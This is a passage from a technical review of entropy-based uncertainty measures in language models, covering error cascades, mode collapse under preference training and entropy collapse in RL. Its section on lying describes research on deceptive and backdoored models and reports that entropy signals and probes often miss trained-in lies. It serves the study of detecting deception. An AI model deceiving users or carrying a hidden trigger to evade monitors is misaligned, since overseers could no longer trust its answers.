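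The other two quantities fall more slowly because the reference model keeps assigning low probability to text that builds on the error. The standard deviation settles only 9% above its earlier level and entropy 11% above its own, so the difference between them lasts just a few tokens.

Errors tended to follow errors. In Qwen3-8B's responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims, 50% of the claims after an unsupported one were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those after a supported one. The ratio of these rates was 1.71, but only 1.08 for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B. Some of the clustering may arise because a response moves between familiar and unfamiliar parts of its topic.

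Chakrabarti then tested whether semantic entropy detects the later errors. Across four Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on those that started a run. There were 10,900 later claims and 2,858 first ones, a ratio of nearly four to one. Much of this imbalance came from the smallest model, which had a ratio of six to one, compared with about two to one for Qwen3-8B.

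The explanation for the entropy spike doesn't account for this result, because Chakrabarti computed semantic entropy from 25 other responses to the original prompt, which did not contain the earlier error. A small entailment model labeled each response as entailing the claim, contradicting it or neutral, and the score was the entropy over those three labels. If none of the other responses mention the claim, all 25 labels are neutral and the score is zero. A single response that does mention it raises the score to 0.17 nats, which is also the average for Qwen3-8B's later errors. Later errors may therefore score lower simply because they concern details that the other responses don't mention. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem in long texts by asking a direct question about each claim.

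The comparison also includes only unsupported claims. If semantic entropy is also lower for supported claims that come later in a response, the detector might rank later claims just as well as earlier ones. Chakrabarti acknowledges that detectors still need to be compared directly on the later errors.

Chakrabarti also used the reference model to change what the model wrote. He reshaped the model's distribution wherever the reference strongly favoured a token that the model underrated, reducing the variance while keeping the bias fixed. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by between 35% and 74% in six models from three families. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 35% to 13%. These are best-case figures, because Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results. The method also needs a stronger model running alongside, so a user could not apply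 it to the strongest model available.

These disagreement measurements all depend on the choice of reference model. Chakrabarti repeated the analysis with Qwen3-32B and with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model from another developer, and entropy again fell fastest. But with DeepSeek-V3 as the reference for Qwen3-8B, the spikes in bias and standard deviation halved within about one token, so they were much less persistent than in the table. A reference model may also share the model's mistake, so disagreement can be close to zero on a false claim. The finding that errors follow errors is less affected because it relies on the web searches, not on the reference.

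The paper's title misleadingly claims that larger models are less reliable. Qwen3-32B's rate of unsupported claims rose from 11% at the start of a response to about 28% at the end, while Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 63% to about 72%. The larger model deteriorated more, in both relative terms and percentage points, but was far more accurate throughout. Chakrabarti measured reliability in models with up to 32 billion parameters and tested semantic entropy in models with up to 8 billion, all without step-by-step reasoning, so it is unknown whether the same pattern holds in much larger reasoning models.

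### Does lying change a model's entropy?

A model lies when it says something false while representing the truth internally. Lying could raise or lower entropy. Most questions have one true answer and many false ones, so choosing among the false ones might raise it. But a model that always tells the same lie could have entropy near zero.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested the average probability of the tokens in a response, a measure closely related to token entropy. They gave Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B scenarios with conflicting incentives, such as commercial pressure, but no instruction to lie. Another model read the reasoning and the answer and flagged deceptive responses. As an alternative signal, they asked each model how likely its answer was to be factually correct.

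Low reported belief was a fairly good sign of deception, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen on two benchmarks and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM. Token probability did worse for both models. The exception was GPT-OSS on one benchmark, where token probability reached 0.75 and reported belief only 0.60, but that result comes from about 30 deceptive responses. Token probabilities also changed with the prompt in different ways for different models, so a monitor could not assume that deceptive text is always more or always less predictable.

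Token probability and a model's reported confidence could both fail to distinguish false answers from correct ones in models trained to give false answers. Asad and colleagues tested backdoored models, which answer yes-or-no questions correctly unless the user's message contains an irrelevant trigger. One version of Qwen2.5-72B gave false answers when the message contained a female name. The AUROCs for its token probabilities and confidence reports were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model's average reported belief in its false answers was 0.87.

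Given the high reported belief, this model may not have been lying at all. Training may have changed what it treats as true, or taught it to produce a false answer automatically. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If they didn't, a detector that finds nothing unusual may be working correctly.

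Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning. One kind of model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but when asked, it says it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers compared these models with ordinary models prompted to lie about trivia.

One of their detectors prompts a model with unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie and feeds the log-probabilities of the answers to a trained classifier. It uses the same kind of output data as an entropy measure, though it isn't one. On prompted lies, this classifier and two probes of internal activations had median balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers) between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the classifier and the older probe fell to about 0.5,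 which is chance, and the newer probe fell to 0.65.

A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. That comparison favours the judge, because Cooney and colleagues selected models whose reasoning reveals their beliefs.

Entropy-like signals thus detect some lies that a prompt induces, but there is no good evidence that they detect lies that come from training. These studies also have not tested semantic entropy on models that learned to lie in training. Semantic entropy should be low for any model that has learned to deny something consistently, because it measures only variation between answers.

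### Other ways to catch a consistent error

Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method by rephrasing the question and comparing the answers. This could catch the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, because the model had, by definition, answered those questions correctly under another prompt. If one wording always produces "Arctic fox" and another always produces "polar bear", the entropy is zero for each wording but 0.69 nats for the combined answers.

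Confident errors are harder to catch this way than other errors on known questions. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between the confident errors from two groups of prompts, dividing the number of errors in both sets by the number in either. On Natural Questions, the average overlap was 13% to 27% when they used semantic entropy to measure certainty, compared with 4% to 10% for equally large random samples of errors. Most confident errors therefore still depended on the prompt. But a misconception that the model learned in training may survive every rewording.

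Comparing different models can also expose errors that one model repeats. On questions that two models could both answer, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%, so a second model would often give a different answer when the first was wrong. The difference alone doesn't show which model is wrong. The result also covers only such questions, and models trained on similar text may well share misconceptions.

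Researchers train probes of a model's internal states on answers labeled right or wrong, which gives the probes an outside reference that entropy lacks. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes on 11 models using TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. The probes had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 and far outperformed semantic entropy, but only tied with it on ordinary questions. This suggests that models often represent the difference between a misconception and the truth, even when their output doesn't show it.

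There are two reasons for caution. Cho and colleagues gave the models ready-made right and wrong answers from the dataset, so the probes did not have to find errors in the models' own text. Also, a probe trained on one dataset was close to useless on others, with AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several datasets together raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

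Simhi and colleagues tested probes on models' own errors. Methods based on certainty did well on average but poorly on confident errors, while the probes did about equally well on confident and other errors. Adding more confident errors to the training data improved results by another 1% to 5%.

Probes for deception have given mixed results. *Rift* (2026) reports that a measure of internal activity was higher for every lie a model invented than for the matching truthful answer (an AUROC of 1), and that telling the model to hide its deception did not help it evade detection. But these lies were prompted, and the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested also did well on prompted lies. Their best probe reads one layer at one token. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that this probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on seven of the models trained to lie, and proposes probes that read six layers and every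 token of the last exchange.

Checking claims against outside sources is the most direct remedy for a false statement about the world, because the result doesn't depend on how confident or consistent the model was. It catches learned misconceptions and is the natural way to catch invented citations. It takes more work than reading probabilities, since each claim needs a search and a judgement, and it works only when a reliable source exists. A search can confirm that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but no outside source records whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

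## What does preference training do to the spread of answers?

Preference training usually concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. Researchers call it mode collapse when samples keep repeating one answer or style. *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random day of the week, and that four cities make up 75% of Gemma-3's answers when asked to name one. A uniform choice among seven days has an entropy of 1.95 nats, while Qwen3's has at most about 0.86.

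This matters for safety because semantic entropy relies on variation between samples, and training can remove the variation while leaving the errors.

### How a small preference becomes near-certainty

RLHF looks for the distribution over responses, π, that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π||π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward model's score for response y, and π_ref is the model before this stage of training, known as the reference policy. The coefficient β sets the penalty for moving away from π_ref. Writing out the KL divergence gives

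J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) + β ln π_ref(y) − β ln π(y)]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise J, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every response. That derivative is r(y) + β ln π_ref(y) − β ln π(y) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. DPO has the same optimum.

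For two answers A and B, the new ratio of their probabilities is therefore the old ratio multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that people prefer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) (the Bradley–Terry model). Under this assumption, a reward gap of 0.5 means that 62% of raters prefer A. If the starting model splits evenly between the two answers and β is 0.1, the new ratio is exp(5), or 148 to 1. The model now gives A about 99% of the time, and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.04 nats.

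The table shows the same 62% preference with other values of β. The last column gives the chance that ten samples all agree, in which case semantic entropy is zero.

| β | Probability of the preferred answer | Entropy in nats | Chance that ten samples agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62% | 0.66 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.58 | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.04 | 93.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.995% | 0.0005 | 99.95% |

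At β = 1, the model gives each answer exactly as often as raters prefer it. But *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1. In the paper's example, 80% of people prefer one answer, and the trained model gives it 99.9999% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure comes from maximising expected reward and that the penalty only resists it. The formula supports the second view in one respect, because without any penalty the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Slocum and colleagues' underlying complaint is that one coefficient, β, controls both variety and closeness to the starting model.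 The penalty −β KL(π||π_ref) equals β times the entropy of π plus β times the average of ln π_ref, so a developer who raises β to get more variety also ties the model more closely to its starting behaviour and gives up some of what the training was for.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps the probability of every response the starting model could give above zero, and concludes that this prevents mode collapse. But an answer with a probability of 0.0001% will practically never appear in ten samples.

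The derivation describes the end point of training, which real models usually don't reach. Two of the models discussed below were trained on preferences with β = 0.1 and lost very little variety by one measure.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

If two answers earn the same reward, the formula leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, so a good answer that was rare before training stays rare. This is one reason why *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) concludes that the objective itself reduces diversity, whatever algorithm optimises it. But the formula alone doesn't explain why a model that can produce many equally good jokes would converge on one.

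Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour familiar text, as psychological research on familiarity and fluency would predict. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y) + noise

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Typical text has a high probability under a base model, so ln π_ref(y) serves as the measure of familiarity. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

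π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, only the first factor varies, so training has the same effect as lowering the temperature, applied to whole responses instead of single tokens.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still found the more probable response more helpful, with α = 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5.

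With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, so two equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would end up at 0.94 and 0.06. These numbers are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. HelpSteer's ratings also may not be on the same scale as a reward model's scores. Equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, so part of the apparent bias may be a reasonable preference for text that is easier to read.

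### How often do all the samples agree?

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, studied how this narrowing affects uncertainty measures by sampling ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single group, so the entropy over groups was zero.

This result depends on how the answers are grouped. The 40% comes from a method that merges answers with enough pairs of adjacent letters in common. Comparing embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text, raises the figure to 79%. Liu also tested mutual entailment, the method closest to the original semantic entropy, on a subset of 200 questions. The letter-pair method produced a single group for 28.5% of these questions, but mutual entailment did so for only 6% to 9%.

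Liu argues that entailment is too strict with long answers. This is plausible, but the embeddings have problems too. On 50 questions answered by Mistral 7B, all the answers fell into a single group for 78% of questions with one embedding model and 92% with another, yet the two models' group counts were almost uncorrelated across questions (r = 0.03). Liu reads the two high rates as independent confirmation, but they are weak confirmation if the two methods give different results for which questions have the least varied answers. The checks on the grouping thresholds are also hard to interpret. Requiring more similarity before merging answers should produce fewer single-group questions, but Liu reports that the single-group rate rises from 28% to 55% as the letter-pair threshold goes from 0.3 to 0.5.

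The letter-pair rate also depends on answer length. The main experiment cut answers off at 40 tokens. When Liu allowed up to 200 tokens on a subset of 50 questions, the rate fell from 32% to 8%.

Comparing a model before and after post-training is more informative, because the grouping method stays the same. Liu used letter pairs to group answers to 200 questions and found a single group for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the post-trained one. The average number of groups fell from 9.3 out of ten to 3.6. Some of this fall must reflect more uniform wording, since the method can't distinguish a paraphrase from a new answer.

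Other model families changed much less. The rate after post-training was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 4.0% for Zephyr 7B, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5%, or one question out of 200, for Tulu 3 8B.

Liu also reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the single-group questions. Every score there is zero, and a detector can't rank answers with identical scores, so this result doesn't measure how well the method works elsewhere. On the questions with several groups, semantic entropy scored 0.572 and token entropy 0.587, so the two were about equally weak.

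Token entropy kept some signal on the single-group questions, with an AUROC of 0.603. A model can therefore give the same answer ten times while its token probabilities still show slight uncertainty. This may help explain why perplexity beat semantic entropy on the newer models that Li and colleagues tested. Perplexity also did better on school maths problems, where Liu used it to choose which questions the model should decline.

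### Which stage of training narrows the answers?

Liu traced the change through the training of Zephyr, which started from the base version of Mistral 7B. Zephyr's developers released a checkpoint after each stage.

| Stage | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups out of ten | Token entropy in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.0% | 9.28 | 1.175 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 | 1.055 |
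| After DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.776 |

Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and supervised fine-tuning doesn't. The single-group rate supports this, but it is based on three questions after fine-tuning and eight after DPO. The average number of groups, which is calculated from all 200 questions, fell by about the same amount at each stage.

The table also fits poorly with Liu's claim that DPO preserves token entropy but collapses the diversity of responses. From the base model to the final one, token entropy fell by 34%, while the average entropy over groups fell by only 13%, from 2.17 to 1.90 nats. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because entropy over groups can't exceed 2.30 nats with ten samples, but token entropy didn't hold up better in this family. In the Tulu 3 family, the average number of groups rose slightly after the final stages, from 9.02 to 9.31. That model went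 through both DPO and RLVR, so we can't attribute the rise to either alone.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, better explain why the stages look different across model families. They studied Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released the training data and intermediate checkpoints. Its Think and Instruct versions both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. A third version, RL-Zero, was trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone.

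Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity as the average distance between the outputs' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
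| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, when it was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two other models. DPO then had little left to remove. The Instruct version learned from a wider range of sources and lost more during DPO. How much diversity preference training appears to remove can therefore depend on how much the previous stage left.

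This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data. The Instruct version started from the Think version's fine-tuned checkpoint, so its smaller loss of diversity at the first stage includes a partial recovery from the earlier collapse. It also answers without writing out its reasoning. To check whether the reasoning mattered, Karouzos and colleagues suppressed it in the Think version. Accuracy fell by up to 32 points on hard tasks, but the final answers didn't become more diverse.

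Reinforcement learning restored about 5% of the diversity the Think version had lost and removed some from the Instruct version. This training rewarded answers that passed automatic checks and used no KL penalty, so it differs from the preference training in the derivation above. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's diversity but solved only 50% to 61% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

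Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, which Karouzos and colleagues excluded by measuring diversity among correct outputs only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing faulty programs. About 60% remained on maths, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise formatting instructions. The same fall in diversity can therefore mean that a model has become more reliable on one task but only more repetitive on another.

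The narrowing affected meaning more than wording. In stories, the Think version used a much more varied vocabulary than the base model, but the distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who checks only for repeated phrases could miss this.

### How much variety should a model have?

These studies treat the base model as the standard, but a base model can be too varied. Cao and colleagues found that the text base models generate has more entropy than their loss on human text justifies, so losing some of that entropy may be an improvement.

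Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use human answers as the standard instead. They measure the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which is Σ p(y)² for a distribution p. They then divide the model's figure by the human one. If people split evenly between two options, two of their answers match half the time. If a model splits 99 to 1, two of its answers match 98% of the time, so its ratio is 1.96. The model's answers vary too little if the ratio is above 1 and too much if it is below 1.

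The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On questions from three opinion surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. For programming problems, the researchers compared the programs' structure instead of looking for exact matches. Both Gemma models were too uniform, while both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than the human solutions.

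Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from above and below. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of the human level on every survey. But small datasets could move a ratio further from 1. The Qwen model that started closest to the human level on the General Social Survey rose to a ratio of 2.22 early in fine-tuning, then fell back towards 1 as the dataset grew.

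Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the chance of two model answers matching differs from the chance of two human answers matching by at most the square root of the KL divergence of the human distribution from the model's. A model that fits the human distribution closely must therefore give answers about as varied as humans do. The guarantee doesn't extend to preference training, which moves the model toward a different distribution.

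Response length is another complication, because a longer response has more places to vary. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, account for length with Canopy Entropy, the sequence entropy of complete responses, including uncertainty about where each response ends. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on maths, coding, sentence completion and stories, with 100 responses to each of 100 prompts per task.

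Uncertainty per token fell in all 12 comparisons, often by more than half. Total entropy fell in ten of them. For stories by Gemma 3 12B, it rose by 29%, from 692 to 892 nats, even though the entropy per token fell from about 2.08 to 0.80 nats. Dividing the totals by the rates shows why. The average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,120, partly because base models often treat a prompt as a short passage to continue. (Total entropy also rose by 2% for Qwen3-8B's stories, but that is within the margin of error.)

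So a tuned model can look less diverse per token and more diverse per response. Neither figure alone shows whether its stories differ in substance. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested how entropy per token relates to the distance between the responses' embeddings, controlling for length. The association was about three times as strong in the tuned models (a coefficient of 2.01 compared with 0.69). After tuning, a given rise in token entropy is more likely to reflect a change in meaning, so a warning threshold chosen on a base model won't carry over to a tuned one.

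### When are uniform answers a good thing?

Preference training is often meant to narrow the spread of answers. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, so refusals should be as uniform as possible. Answers about settled facts should be uniform too. One of Liu's single-group questions was what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and all ten answers correctly said that the seeds pass through harmlessly.

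Amplifying the majority can also reduce the effect of random errors in the ratings. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. A model that matched the raters' split exactly would reproduce those errors.

Uniform answers do harm when people really disagree. A model that gives the majority view 99.9999% of the time hides that a fifth of people think otherwise. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, the Think version lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, compared with an average of 62% across all tasks at the end of training.

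Training can weaken a model's ability to give a view other than its default, even when a user asks for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question that named no perspective. As training continued, they also became worse at taking the opposite side when told to. Usually they could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view; they rarely recognised it and still didn't give it. DPO and RLHF had similar effects. Training the models to recognise each view restored much of the lost ability while largely preserving their default answers. The experiments used deliberately one-sided data, so they show that this loss can happen but not how far it has affected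 deployed models.

The other harm is that preference training can hide a model's doubt. Suppose a model answers Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40% when asked for Australia's capital. Its entropy is 0.67 nats, a useful sign that it is unsure. If raters slightly prefer Sydney, perhaps because it is more familiar, a reward gap of 0.5 with β = 0.1 makes the model answer Sydney 99% of the time. If they prefer Canberra by the same amount, the model answers Canberra more than 99% of the time. The entropy is below 0.06 nats in both cases. Training has made the model's answers more consistent without necessarily adding any knowledge, and in the first case it has turned a confabulation into a confident error.

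Karouzos and colleagues saw a related effect on TruthfulQA. Taking the most common of 16 answers, which usually improves accuracy, reduced it for every model. When a model's most likely answer is a misconception, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to be selected.

### Restoring variety

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but its effect is limited. Liu sampled five answers to each of 50 questions, and all five fell into a single group for 62% of the questions at temperature 0.3 and 38% at 1.5. The earlier arithmetic may explain this. If two answers differ by one token and β is 0.1, undoing the effect of training on that token requires a temperature of 10, which would make the rest of the text gibberish. Slocum and colleagues' example stories already contained strings of non-words at 1.4.

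Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt, which asks the model for several responses at once and a probability for each. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about 67% of the base model's diversity. When Claude Sonnet 4 listed US states this way, its probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in a large body of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

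Most of the diversity gained from verbalized sampling may come from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many valid answers. Within the first 100 answers, Llama 8B found 89% of the valid ones with verbalized sampling and 92% with the plain request. GPT-4o found 78% and 93%. A list has a further drawback for measuring uncertainty, because the model writes each item after seeing the previous ones. The probabilities it reports may therefore not match how often it would give each answer if asked afresh.

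Other remedies change the training objective. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into its two parts and weight each separately, so that developers can increase entropy without tying the model more tightly to its starting behaviour. In the 62% example, raising the weight on entropy from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the split from 99/1 to about 92/8 and increases the entropy from 0.04 to 0.27 nats. In tests on Mistral 7B, they report more varied text with less loss of quality than from raising the temperature. The model also solved more hard maths problems when given repeated attempts and was less overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Quality still declined when the weight on entropy was very large, and the best results came from weights well below the level needed to match the raters' split.

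*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes DivPO, a variant of DPO that chooses preferred examples that are both good and rare. The paper also describes a method that suppresses overused phrases with about 90% effectiveness while reducing quality by less than 1%. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) discusses tie-aware versions of DPO, which let two similarly good responses count as a tie so that training doesn't have to prefer one.

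Several groups have also modified reinforcement learning. GX-Chen et al. rescale the rewards so that every kind of high-scoring answer keeps substantial probability. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards quality and diversity together and trains the model to produce different kinds of answer in response to special tokens in the prompt. Without those tokens, the model behaves as it did before. Dierking and colleagues let developers specify how often each perspective should appear, and use a judge model during training to keep the answers close to those shares.

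Extra variety helps detect errors only if it increases with the model's uncertainty. An objective that rewards variety on every question could make a model vary its answers even where it was reliably correct, which would produce false alarms. Liu suggests judging these methods by whether they bring the single-group rate back down towards the base model's. That rate ignores correctness, so a model that had started giving varied answers about settled facts would pass the test. Slocum and colleagues' calibration results are more relevant because they account for correctness, although multiple-choice questions leave little room for the variation in meaning that semantic entropy measures.

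## Why does entropy fall during reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and does the fall do harm?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually lowers a model's token entropy, often to nearly zero, because it mostly reinforces tokens that were already likely. Researchers call this entropy collapse. Meanwhile, the model's first answer usually becomes more accurate. The possible harm is that the model stops producing rare correct solutions, which it also needs to learn from in later training.

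### One training step

In each training step, the model writes several responses to each maths or coding problem, and an automatic checker gives each response a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in responses that passed and lowers the probability of those in responses that failed.

The size of the change depends on the response's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the other responses to the same problem. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, calculates the advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each successful response has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether or not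 it helped. If all eight responses fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Does accuracy cost entropy?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, on maths and coding problems. They used four RLVR algorithms and, in these runs, did nothing to keep entropy up.

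Entropy dropped steeply at the start of every run and then kept declining towards zero. Averaged over 11 runs of 2,400 updates each, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 updates. By update 800, the figures were 94% and 93%. Cui and colleagues found that one curve fitted the relationship in all their experiments:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on validation problems, H is the average token entropy, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the training data. Since exp(0) = 1, the curve implies that accuracy can't rise above b − a, its value at zero entropy. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, for example, accuracy is 27% at 0.5 nats, 38% at 0.1 nats and 40% at zero.

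Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of about one percentage point. The curve's constants were about the same for three different algorithms and changed smoothly with model size.

None of this shows that lower entropy causes higher accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve with two adjustable constants could fit them well even if neither affected the other. A better test is to keep entropy from falling and see whether accuracy still rises. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped, recovered and then stayed near that level. Accuracy on AIME 2024,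 a set of competition maths problems, kept improving and overtook that of the ordinary run, which had levelled off early.

The ceiling therefore applies to runs in which nobody intervenes, not to RLVR in general. Cui and colleagues caution that the law may not be universal, because other teams saw different patterns with other models and data. They also had less success with a plain entropy bonus. Small weights did almost nothing, a weight of 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it stable without improving accuracy over the other runs.

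### Why reinforcing likely tokens lowers entropy

The direction of the change follows from the softmax function. Suppose an update changes each token's logit by a small amount Δz(x). The token's probability then changes by about

Δp(x) ≈ p(x) [Δz(x) − m], where m = Σ p(y) Δz(y)

so a token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, m. Entropy is −Σ p(x) ln p(x), and the changes in probability must sum to zero, so the change in entropy is about −Σ Δp(x) ln p(x). Substituting the first expression gives

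ΔH ≈ −Σ p(x) [Δz(x) − m] ln p(x) = −Cov(ln p, Δz)

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from p. It is positive when the update raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, and entropy then falls.

A distribution over two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.500 nats. Raising the likely token's logit by 0.1 gives a covariance of 0.8 × 0.2 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.2) × 0.1 = 0.022. The formula therefore predicts that entropy falls to 0.478 nats, which matches the exact value to three decimal places. Raising the unlikely token's logit by 0.1 increases the entropy to 0.522 nats.

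RLVR could raise or lower entropy, depending on which token leads to a correct answer. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%, and the choice between them determines whether the answer is right. The average update is equally large whichever token is correct, but if the model is well calibrated, the likelier token is correct 80% of the time. Entropy therefore falls in four out of five such cases. In the fifth it rises only temporarily, because it peaks when the two tokens are equally likely and falls again as the correct token becomes more likely still.

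The formula works well even though it treats each logit as a separate adjustable number. In a real network, all the logits depend on shared parameters. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout and closely tracked the fall in entropy. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's confident choices were more often right. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared the formula's predictions with the measured change in entropy between successive checkpoints. The formula predicted the right direction in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 13% in the size of the change.

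A few tokens account for much of the effect. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues used this to design two remedies. Clip-Cov leaves a few randomly chosen high-covariance tokens out of the update. KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks. The second row is clip-higher, an older remedy explained in the next subsection.

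| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Once entropy had levelled off under GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. But Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance, so the improvement may depend more on which updates these methods restrain than on how much entropy remains.

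### Clipping moves entropy too

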